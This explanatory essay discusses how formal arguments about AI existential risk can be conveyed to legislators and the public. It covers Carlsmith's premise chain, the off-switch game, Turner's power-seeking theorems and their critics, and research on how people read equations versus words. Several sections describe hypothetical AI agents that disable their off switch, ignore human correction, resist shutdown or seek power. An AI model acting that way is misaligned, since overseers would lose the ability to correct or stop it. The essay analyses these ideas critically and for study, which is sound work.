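# Communicating formal AI risk arguments to readers without technical training

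## What is a formal argument about AI risk, and who has to judge it?

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing control of their future to machines. Most of them make the case in ordinary prose. A smaller body of work states part of it in formal notation, which uses symbols with fixed rules, such as equations, inequalities, probability expressions and logical quantifiers. The people who have to decide whether to believe the case and what to do about it include voters, legislators, legislative staff and journalists. Few of them read equations in their work, and people disagree about whether notation helps these readers judge the argument or gets in their way.

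### What makes an argument formal

In logic, an argument is a set of sentences consisting of a conclusion and the premises that support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments and Inferences* calls an argument valid when the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. A valid argument can still have false premises.

In a formal argument, the conclusion follows from the pattern of the argument, whatever words go into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an example that isn't formal, in which Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son and therefore Greg's cousin. The conclusion follows, but only because of what the family words mean. *Logical Form and Formal Validity*, an introductory course page, invites students to type any nouns into a pattern that begins "No ... are ...". One way of filling it in is: no mammals are egg-layers, all platypuses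 are mammals, therefore platypuses are not egg-layers. The conclusion is false because the first premise is false. Since the pattern is valid, someone who rejects the conclusion knows to look for the mistake in the premises.

In practice, an argument is formal to the extent that its author has defined the terms, listed the premises and stated the rules that lead from them to the conclusion. Formal arguments usually use symbols, but numbered English sentences can be nearly as formal. Arguments about AI risk tend to combine proof with evidence. Part of the argument may be a theorem, whose premises guarantee its conclusion. The rest is a claim that real AI systems resemble the ones in the theorem, and evidence can only make that claim more or less likely.

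### Probability, utility and expected value

Much of the vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk.

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). A 0.6 probability of rain this morning can mean that it rains on 60% of similar mornings, or that someone is 60% confident it will rain on this one. For an event with no past cases to count, such as an AI catastrophe, a probability usually expresses someone's confidence.

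A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Suppose that five mornings in ten start cloudy, and that rain follows on four of the cloudy mornings and two of the clear ones. Rain falls on six mornings in ten, so its probability is 0.6. Given clouds, its probability is 4 in 5, or 0.8, written P(rain | clouds) = 0.8, where the bar means "given". The chance of both a cloudy start and rain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the four mornings in ten. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.6 would give 0.3, which is too low because rain is more likely on cloudy mornings. A conjunctive argument, one whose conclusion requires several premises to all be true, calls for the same multiplication, with each premise's probability conditional on the premises before it.

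Utility is a number for how much someone prefers an outcome, which need not match how much money or pleasure it brings. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and when the values are utilities, philosophers call the result expected utility. The standard advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. With the utilities in the middle column below, taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

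| | First set of utilities | Second set of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying an umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected value of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected value of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

The right-hand column ranks the three outcomes in the same order but leads to the opposite advice. A walker who says only "I like my hands free, and I hate getting wet" has not given enough information to decide, because the advice depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are. People often leave that out in everyday speech.

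A decision-theoretic claim is about what an agent should or will choose, given its probabilities and values. What an agent should choose can differ from what it will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory often predicts human choices badly, but this does not settle whether people ought to follow it. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four standing challenges to the theory as advice, all of which can apply to an argument about human extinction: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

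### Three arguments

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known chain of premises. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It makes six claims about the world by 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over humans would bring them and beat the best people at tasks that confer power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term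 potential. Each premise after the first ends with the upright bar ("given") and the numbers of the premises before it, and there is little other notation. Carlsmith concludes that the chance of all six holding is disturbingly high. He put it at about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later.

Not every formal argument about AI risk predicts catastrophe. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a game between a human and a robot to model when a machine would have reason to let a person turn it off. They concluded that a robot that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure what the human wants, and treats the human's decision to press the switch as evidence about it, has an incentive to leave the switch alone, provided the human does not make too many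 mistakes. They therefore suggest that designers build machines with an appropriate amount of doubt about their own objectives.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to address a question that others had debated in words. Some researchers held that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and others replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which they treat as a way of seeking power. The theorems are about agents that always act optimally. Turner and colleagues leave extending them to trained, real-world systems to future work, and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

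*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the game to cover any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended it to players who see only part of the situation. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, published on Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning blog in November 2026, Nayebi asked what an agent must contain to perform well and what guarantees of control over it are possible. Other formal work studies training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to features inside a language model, and reports that the equation accurately accounts for how those features change as the model learns to solve mathematics problems.

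The most recent example is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij and six co-authors published on December 3, 2026. It gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The paper describes the current discussion as dominated by qualitative arguments and proposes measurement as a shared way to test them.

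### The readers

The audience extends beyond researchers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says on the same web page that its chief executive has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate.

The senators he addressed are well educated, but mostly not in mathematics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), 96 per cent of House members and 99 per cent of senators hold at least a bachelor's degree. Law is among the most common professions, and 31 per cent of House members and 47 per cent of senators have law degrees and have practised. When it opened, this Congress of 541 members included 10 engineers, 2 physicists and 2 chemists. These figures do not measure how much statistics members know, but they suggest that the typical legislator has more practice in questioning a witness's wording than in reading a conditional probability.

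Legislators also rely on staff to read long documents and summarize them. At least 91 members had been congressional staffers themselves, and eleven House members had been reporters or journalists, who similarly condense information for the public. So a formal argument may reach its final judge as a memo or a news story by someone who was not sure what the bar in its notation meant. The public is the most varied group, with some people who could check a proof and many who have not seen an equation since school.

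### Understanding, belief and trust

Readers with no technical training can understand an argument without being persuaded by it. Comprehension is what a reader can correctly restate, infer or apply after reading, as shown by a test. Persuasion is a change in what a reader believes or supports, whether or not the reader understood the argument. Suppose a senator's aide reads Carlsmith's six premises. She can restate them, explain why each depends on the ones before, and work out how the total changes if she halves one of the probabilities. But she finds the fourth premise far-fetched, and her opinion doesn't change.

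Her colleague gives up at the first vertical bar, decides that anyone who writes like that must know the subject, and drafts a memo in favour of regulation. The text has high perceived credibility for him, meaning that it seems expert, rigorous or trustworthy. It has also persuaded him, though he would fail the aide's test.

Conversely, a reporter might read a conversational version without symbols, follow every step, agree, and privately decide the author isn't a serious thinker.

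Arguments aim to persuade, as the textbook *The Basics of Logical Analysis* puts it, but logicians do not judge them by whether they succeed, because some logically bad arguments are very persuasive. Similarly, if support for AI regulation rises in a survey after people read an argument, that is evidence that the argument persuaded them, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood it.

### The dispute over notation

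The first argument against showing symbols to these readers is that some may be unable to read them. Someone who cannot read the line P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) can skip it or take it on trust, but cannot judge it. A former prosecutor may quickly see how much Carlsmith's second premise depends on the words "strong incentives", but cannot apply that skill when a letter replaces the premise.

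Notation also doesn't remove doubtful assumptions. Part of the original off-switch analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human's mistakes follow one particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* called such assumptions "typically not realistic". The assumptions were stated openly, but only someone who could read the formulas could have raised this objection.

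Defenders of notation answer that prose hides more than notation does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that the debate about switching machines off had relied largely on informal arguments. Some people said a machine has no reason to resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, had replied that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Both remarks sound sensible, and rereading them doesn't show which is right. To model the problem as a game, the researchers had to specify what the robot knows and how reliably the human chooses, and whether the robot resists turned out to depend on both.

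Carlsmith gives probabilities for a similar reason. He thinks they communicate his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive, though he asks readers to hold the numbers very lightly. Two officials can both sign a statement about "significant risk" while one has 1 per cent in mind and the other 40 per cent.

Rewording can also change the claim itself. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a set of short named claims, but says the two sets are closely related, not identical. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with "strategic awareness", a reasonably accurate model of what gaining and keeping power over humans would lead to. The review has a claim about "situational awareness", a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or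 in use. A legislator who read about one and then heard testimony about the other could easily miss the difference.

Many authors already present their arguments both in words and formally. The entry *expected utility* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, first explains the idea as scoring outcomes, guessing their probabilities and comparing average scores, then restates it "more formally". The off-switch paper likewise describes its game in words before setting out the formal model. A writer with two pages and a busy reader still has to decide what to cut. The right choice depends on how much of an equation a lawyer or a reporter takes in, and on how many of its assumptions are kept when it is restated in a sentence.

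## What is lost when a theorem is put into ordinary words?

The off-switch game is small enough to work through by hand, so a plain-language version can be checked against the original step by step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot one possible action and three ways to proceed. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce what it intends and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

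### Working through the off-switch game

Suppose the action is selling the human's old car. The game scores every outcome by its value to her, with 0 if the robot is switched off. The robot aims for the highest score but is uncertain how she feels about the car. It assigns a 0.8 probability to her being glad to see the car go, worth +10, and a 0.2 probability to her being heartbroken, worth −20. Call this uncertain value U.

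Selling at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human stops the sale only when it would hurt her, she gets +10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth 8. The extra 4 points are the expected loss that she prevents.

In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for expected value and max(U, 0) is the larger of U and 0. The larger of the two is never less than either one, so its average is never less than E[U], the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse on average than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks that both help and harm are possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

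If the human makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the sale is good or bad for her, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

| How often she errs | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| 1 time in 10 | 6.8 | 4 | Wait |
| 1 time in 3 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 1 time in 2 | 2 | 4 | Act |

Once she errs more than a third of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the probability that she wants to sell at 0.99, it does better by ignoring her once she errs more than about one time in fifty. If it is certain, any chance of error is enough. Ignoring the human is sometimes the right design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling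 alone.

A newspaper might report all this as "Robots that are unsure what people want will let people switch them off." That sentence drops several assumptions:

- The robot's only aim is the human's good. A robot that was just as unsure of her wishes but aimed to earn money for its maker would have no such reason to wait.
- The robot is unsure whether the action helps or harms. If it thinks the sale is worth either 5 or 10, stopping it can only lose value, and the slightest risk of human error favours acting.
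- The human knows what the robot plans and usually judges it correctly.
- Waiting costs nothing, and neither does disabling the switch.
- The choice comes up once, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.
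- The robot calculates correctly, using probabilities that are its own. Nothing in the game makes them accurate, and a robot that is confidently wrong has little reason to wait.

The newspaper's sentence also leaves out a drawback of doubt. In the researchers' simulations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified was easier to correct but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

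Most of this fits into a longer sentence without symbols: a robot that aims only at someone's good, and can't tell whether its plan would help or hurt her, has reason to let her decide, provided she is usually right and waiting has no downside. Ordinary English has words for all of the assumptions, so the newspaper's sentence left them out because it was short.

### What the power-seeking theorems are about

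The obvious headline for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is "Mathematicians prove AI will seek power". Its lead author, Alexander Turner, explained the idea with a small game in his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of making choices one step at a time.) In the game, the player can eat candy or wait, and a player who waits can then choose between chocolate and a hug. Whatever the player gets lasts forever.

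A reward function represents the player's goal by giving each situation a number for how good it is. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to candy, chocolate and the hug. Candy gets the 3 in two of them, and chocolate or the hug gets it in the other four. A player who cares almost entirely about the long run should therefore wait in four of the six cases, simply because waiting leads to two of the three endings. If shutdown replaces candy and there are ten endings in total, shutdown is the best ending in only a tenth of the cases.

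Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the situations. In the theorems, "most reward functions" means roughly that at least as many shufflings favour one choice as favour the other, so an even split is enough. Turner and colleagues are counting shufflings, each with equal weight, not AI systems that anyone has built or is likely to build.

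A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and an "optimal" policy is one that no other rule can beat. The theorems assume a finite number of situations, each fully visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues point out that many real tasks are only partly visible.

"Power", printed in small capitals to mark the technical sense, is roughly the best result an agent could achieve from its current situation, averaged over many possible goals. If the rewards in the candy game are random numbers between 0 and 1, a player stuck with candy can expect 1/2, while a player who has waited can take the better of two rewards and expect 2/3. An action is power-seeking, relative to another, if it leads to situations where the agent has more power. By this definition, a Pac-Man player seeks power by keeping away from the ghosts, and a robot crossing a room seeks power by not breaking a vase,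 since breaking it would rule out some futures.

In ordinary English, someone who seeks power wants control over other people. A lay reader of the headline will probably picture an ambitious machine, take "AI" to mean current or upcoming systems, and read "will" as a forecast. But Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking, as they define it, takes power away from others. They also deny having proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Experiments would be needed to show how much such wording changes readers' beliefs.

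Their own discussion makes the headline easier to write, though. They consider a hypothetical real-world agent and say that agents of the kind in their theorems would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They then conjecture, using that word, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. A reporter who read only the discussion could easily leave out that label.

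### How much the theorems predict

The theorems are part of a longer debate about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Philosophers have mostly asked what the proofs imply about behaviour rather than whether they are correct.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we can predict about her from her rationality alone. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. With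 more options, or a series of choices, he finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her current desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later.

The first of these biases can be small. In his example with three acts, it changes their chances from a third each to about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

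Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help many agents reach their goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

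He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems support a different premise. If an AI system already had goals that required disempowering humanity, the theorems would give a reason to expect it to resist being shut down. This is a useful reply to people who say they would simply turn the system off. But it doesn't show that the system would have such goals, since an agent could equally seek the best position from which to save the whales.

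Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point. They observe that states seek power but need not obliterate all their competitors, since a state may also care somewhat about the people living in rival states.

The main defence, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is only partial. Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier working paper, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees that the existing theorems assume too much, including that an agent's goal is a sum of rewards collected over time. He rebuilds the argument for agents that can rank final outcomes in any way, and concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals.

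Tarsney also proves a limit on how far this helps with prediction. Often we can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The choice between a fortune and a large following might be an example. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so Tarsney's defence applies most to the extreme cases that worry people and less to everyday ones. He does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and says he is unsure how much weight to give it.

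Turner's own later criticism is harsher in one respect. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He said the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of reward. The theorems assume an agent whose goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but in actual training reward only strengthens behaviours, and the resulting system need not aim at reward at all. He added that follow-up work had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically.

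Turner expected the post to harm the intuitions of alignment researchers, who could follow the mathematics. Better wording would not have solved this problem. A policymaker could learn exactly what "most", "optimal" and "power" mean in the theorems and still be wrong to apply the result to a chatbot.

### What short versions drop

Moving a quantifier, a word such as "all", "most" or "any", can change what a claim means. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any single place where an agent could stay forever, most goals make it best to end up somewhere else. If there are ten possible endings, each equally likely to be the best, nine goals in ten avoid any given one. "Most goals avoid shutdown" is then true, but so is "most goals avoid standing forever in the middle of the room". Shutdown differs in that the agent cannot leave it. A robot can cross the middle of the room on its way elsewhere,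 but if it would do better elsewhere, it must never enter shutdown. "AI avoids shutdown" leaves out the comparison with other endings and makes it sound as if machines especially fear being turned off.

Putting a theorem into ordinary words also makes idealised agents sound like real ones. The human in the basic off-switch game never makes a mistake, but a newspaper would just write "people". Optimal agents are even less like real ones. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader choosing the winning lottery ticket, so their definition of power would imply that the reader has the power to win. They agree that this seems wrong, and offer a revised definition based on the policies an agent knows about.

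Some losses are hard to see because the words don't change. "Power", "rational" and "reward" all have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones. Readers who see an unfamiliar symbol know they need a definition, but they can read a familiar word with the wrong meaning and not notice. Gallow shows why the definition matters. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, then power is useful by definition, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will wave candles around. Sharadin similarly argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the case for catastrophe needs an account of what "promoting" a goal is, and that the existing accounts don't support that case.

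Finally, conditional claims become predictions when "has an incentive to, provided that" is shortened to "will". Even the "tend to" in the title of Turner and colleagues' paper depends on the environment. They describe an environment where the route with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals, because seeking power there is a detour. A headline in the future tense leaves out that exception. It also turns a claim about what would be best for an agent into a claim about what the agent will do, a step that Gallow and Thorstad dispute.

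### When the symbols hide the weak premise

Notation can mislead too. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can go into a right-hand room, go into a left-hand room or be shut down. Thorstad sums up the result as a chain, right ≥ left ≥ shutdown, with a small "most" beside each sign. Each comparison holds for most shufflings, but the whole order may not. If six shufflings in ten favour right over left, and six in ten favour left over shutdown, as few as two in ten might do both. Anyone who remembers school algebra will still take the chain to mean that most shufflings put the three in that order. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading their results about power in this way.

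The more serious difficulty is that saying "most" assumes every shuffling deserves equal weight. In Thorstad's example, he could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. Half of the possible shufflings therefore favour robbery, but nobody would say that he had an even chance of becoming a robber. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, there are 24 ways to shuffle the four numbers, and helping comes out best in only 6 of them. The share that favours crime rises from a half to three quarters only because the list of crimes got longer.

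The count also depends on how someone draws the diagram. Suppose a machine has nine possible endings if it stays on and one if it is off, and rewards are assigned at random. Being off is then best for one goal in ten. Thorstad suggests replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states where the machine does harmless things such as counting sheep. It can move among these states but never leave them. If Dreamland has 91 states, the best ending lies there for 91 goals in 100.

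If most agents would enter Dreamland, people could remove the danger by building one. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that the different ways of counting sheep are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do, and the argument about shutdown is unsupported.

Turner and colleagues were open about the premise. They note in a footnote that some shufflings may be more likely than others in practice, and they grant in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that finding one without bad incentives may be hard. But these caveats take up only a few sentences, while the symbol that relies on equal weights recurs throughout the theorems. Someone checking the proof line by line would have no reason to stop at that symbol, because the proof is correct. The story of the old lady takes a minute to read,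 requires no mathematics, and directly raises the question of why anyone should count this way.

Tarsney defends treating all goals alike as a way of representing ignorance about what an agent wants, and he uses a similar assumption in his own proofs. In his view, the result is a default tendency, which is dangerous only if developers can't be confident that training has removed it. He thinks it is unclear whether that confidence will be hard to achieve.

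Thorstad's story also contains a premise. It is convincing because readers know how decent people grow up, and know that kindness to old ladies isn't a matter of chance. Applying the story to a machine assumes that training shapes a machine's values at least roughly as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. Thorstad argues for this, saying that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training data to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But that argument isn't in the story, so a reader could be persuaded without noticing that one was needed.

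## Do readers understand equations less well than words and examples?

Thorstad's story about the old lady uses the same way of counting as the chain of inequalities from Turner and colleagues' theorems, but a reader could easily follow one and not the other. Mathematics teachers also choose between stories and symbols when they introduce algebra, and education researchers have measured how students do with each.

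### Stories, plain words and equations

In *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, Koedinger and Nathan (2004) gave high-school algebra students the same problems in three forms. In one story, a waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and finds he earned $81.90. In the plain-word version, students look for the number that gives 81.9 when multiplied by 6 and then increased by 66. The equation is x × 6 + 66 = 81.90.

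In one group, 76 students solved 66 per cent of problems written as stories, 62 per cent of those written in plain words and 43 per cent of those written as equations. Another 171 students solved 70, 61 and 42 per cent respectively. Most of the 67 high-school mathematics teachers in an earlier survey had predicted that the stories would be harder than the equations.

Students rarely solved a story by first turning it into an equation, the extra step that would make sense of the teachers' prediction. On stories like Ted's, where the starting number is unknown, they translated the problem into algebra only 5 per cent of the time. Half the time they worked backwards, subtracting $66 in tips from $81.90 to get $15.90, then dividing by 6 hours to get $2.65. When they were given the equation instead, they wrote nothing 32 per cent of the time.

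The plain-word version is the more useful comparison for arguments about AI, because readers are familiar with tips but have no experience of superintelligent machines. Students got most of the benefit of stories just from reading "some number" in place of x. The setting helped further only when the problems contained decimals, where students solved 64 per cent of the stories and 47 per cent of the plain-word versions, because people who are thinking about money are less likely to add dollars to cents.

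Words can also be harder to understand. Koedinger and Nathan cite an older experiment in which first-graders were told that Mary has 6 marbles and John has 2. Only 27 per cent could say how many marbles John has "less than Mary", though all of them could work out 6 − 2. In another experiment, nursery-school children heard about 5 birds and 3 worms. When asked how many more birds than worms there were, 17 per cent answered correctly, compared with 83 per cent when asked how many birds don't get a worm.

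### When the unknown appears twice

Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, asked why schools would teach equations if stories were always easier, and looked for problems where equations are easier. They call a story a grounded representation, because it refers to familiar objects and events, and compare it with a symbolic representation of the same problem, such as an equation. They gave six problems to each of 153 students in algebra courses at a state university, varying which ones were presented as stories and which as equations.

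| What the student has to find | Equation | Solved as a story | Solved as an equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a doughnut | 7X + 0.12 = 2.57 | 80% | 79% |
| A waiter's hourly wage | 6X + 46 = 65.50 | 71% | 80% |
| Size of a lottery win | (X − 64) ÷ 3 = 20.50 | 83% | 23% |
| *Average, unknown mentioned once* | | 78% | 61% |
| Number of boys in a class | X + (X + 6) = 38 | 54% | 71% |
| Original price of some jeans | X − 0.15X = 38.24 | 4% | 29% |
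| Sum at which two currency shops pay the same | 5.7X − 22 = 5.4X | 5% | 41% |
| *Average, unknown mentioned twice* | | 21% | 47% |

In the jeans story, Roseanne pays $38.24 after a 15 per cent discount. The original price appears twice in the calculation, because the discount is a percentage of it and is also subtracted from it. Working backwards fails because undoing the discount requires knowing it in dollars, which depends on the original price. Many students took 15 per cent of $38.24 and added it back, which gives $43.98. In the equation, $38.24 is 85 per cent of the original price, which was therefore $44.99. No student solved the story in its everyday wording, though a few solved a version that spelled out the multiplication and the subtraction.

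The average for problems that mention the unknown twice is the more solid of the two, because equations did better on all three. Stories' advantage on the other three comes entirely from the lottery problem, whose equation has brackets and a division sign. Koedinger and colleagues point out that equations like those in the other two problems of that group are very common in textbooks, while the lottery's form is rare. These students had learned to read some kinds of equation but not others. The lottery equation was also much harder than the one about the boys, which mentions its unknown twice, so an unfamiliar form can matter more than the number of mentions. Six problems are too few to establish how far the pattern extends.

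The pattern held among 65 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, who averaged 719 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admissions test. They did slightly better with stories than with equations on both of the simpler problems (97 against 91 per cent, and 94 against 88). They did better with equations on the problems that mentioned the unknown quantity twice (92 against 86 per cent for the class, 75 against 63 for the jeans, and 94 against 82 for the currency shops).

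Koedinger and colleagues explain the trade-off between stories and equations by four properties, two of which favour stories. Beginners understand stories more easily because the words are familiar. Stories also help people catch mistakes. In a problem about a worker's pay, students never added his 6 hours to his $66 in tips, but they often added 6 and 66 when they saw the same problem as an equation. Even at Carnegie Mellon, students made arithmetic errors on 6.2 per cent of the simpler equations, compared with 1.5 per cent of the matching stories.

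Equations reduce the load on memory. A student can write x − 0.15x and replace it with 0.85x on the next line, without holding the whole problem in mind. Equations are also concise, which should make them quicker to use, though the researchers didn't time anyone. Symbols can also help people avoid a tempting wrong answer. An investment that rises by 10 per cent one month and falls by 10 per cent the next has lost 1 per cent, but many people will say it is back where it started, because "increase" and "decrease" sound like opposites. Someone who works through the algebra is less likely to make this mistake.

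Symbols helped even when students had to supply them. Of the 153 students, 46 used algebra on one of the two-mention stories and an informal method on another. They were right 37 per cent of the time with algebra and 7 per cent without it. Because the same students used both methods, the gap can't come from better students choosing algebra. But 37 per cent is still low, and these students were taking an algebra course. A legislator who last solved an equation thirty years ago would probably get less out of the symbols.

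### Turning a sentence into an equation

In the equation versions, the researchers had already translated the words into equations correctly. In 1982, the education researcher John Clement analysed a well-known error in this kind of translation. He asked university students to write an equation for the statement that a university has six times as many students as professors, using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors. Many, including engineering students, wrote 6S = P. With 60 students and 10 professors, that would mean 360 equals 10. The correct equation is S = 6P.

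Clement traced this reversal error to two habits. Some people copy the sentence into symbols from left to right, so their equation follows its word order but is wrong. Others picture six students next to one professor and write down what they see, using S as a label for students when it should stand for the number of students.

Someone reading about AI could make the same mistake in reverse, by misreading a correct equation. In the earlier example of an agent with ten possible endings, nine times as many goals favour staying on as favour shutting down, so N = 9D, where N is the number of goals that favour staying on and D is the number that favour shutting down. A reader who takes the letters as labels will think that nine goals favour shutting down for every one that favours staying on, and will be wrongly reassured. Substituting N = 9 and D = 1 exposes the mistake, but only a reader who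 suspects a problem will try it.

### Reading without solving

Legislators and journalists mostly read arguments without calculating anything, so Österholm's *Characterizing Reading Comprehension of Mathematical Texts* comes closer to their situation. He wrote two versions of a one-page introduction to group theory, one with symbols and one in only ordinary Swedish. Group theory is the branch of mathematics that studies sets of things and rules for combining them. The symbols were mostly ones the readers knew, such as the equals sign, the plus sign and letters for variables.

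Österholm randomly assigned each of 95 students one version, 61 from the last year of secondary school and 34 from university. They read it once and then answered six questions about it without looking back. The students who read each version knew about the same amount beforehand. The median score out of 19 was 5 for the text without symbols and 3 for the text with them. Both scores are low, so group theory was hard to understand even without symbols.

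All the students also read a page about the Russian revolutions. Among those given the mathematics without symbols, students who understood the history well tended to understand the mathematics well too. Österholm found no such link among those given the version with symbols. Understanding mathematics in plain language seems to depend on ordinary reading ability, which lawyers and reporters have, while reading symbols seems to take a separate skill.

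Taking more mathematics courses did not clearly give students that skill. University students scored a median of 8 on the plain version, compared with 4 for secondary students. On the version with symbols, the medians were 5 and 3, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 16 university students read that version, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

Österholm compares his results with an older study of college students by Watkins, who found that symbols made no difference to those with a limited background and might help more advanced ones. She had students apply what they had read, while he asked his readers what the text said. He suggests that symbols may help readers carry out a procedure but hinder them in grasping a concept. If so, a formula would suit a budget analyst who has to recalculate a risk estimate better than a senator who has to explain what "power-seeking"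 means. Österholm warns against concluding that textbooks should drop symbols. His readers also couldn't go back and reread a line, as a senator's aide could.

He also suggests that symbols may change how people read the surrounding text, for example by making them expect a procedure to follow. A later review, *Do students need to learn how to use their mathematics textbooks?* (Österholm, 2008), concludes that students seem to develop special and undesirable strategies for reading mathematical texts.

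A writer can also print both the words and the formula. In *Multiple symbolic representations*, Ott, Brünken and colleagues (2018) tested this in propositional logic, which studies how words such as "and", "or" and "if" combine statements. They divided 146 university students into six groups, and those given both text and a formula solved problems better than those given only one. In a small follow-up that tracked the eye movements of 19 people, readers looked at the text most, whether it came with a formula or a picture.

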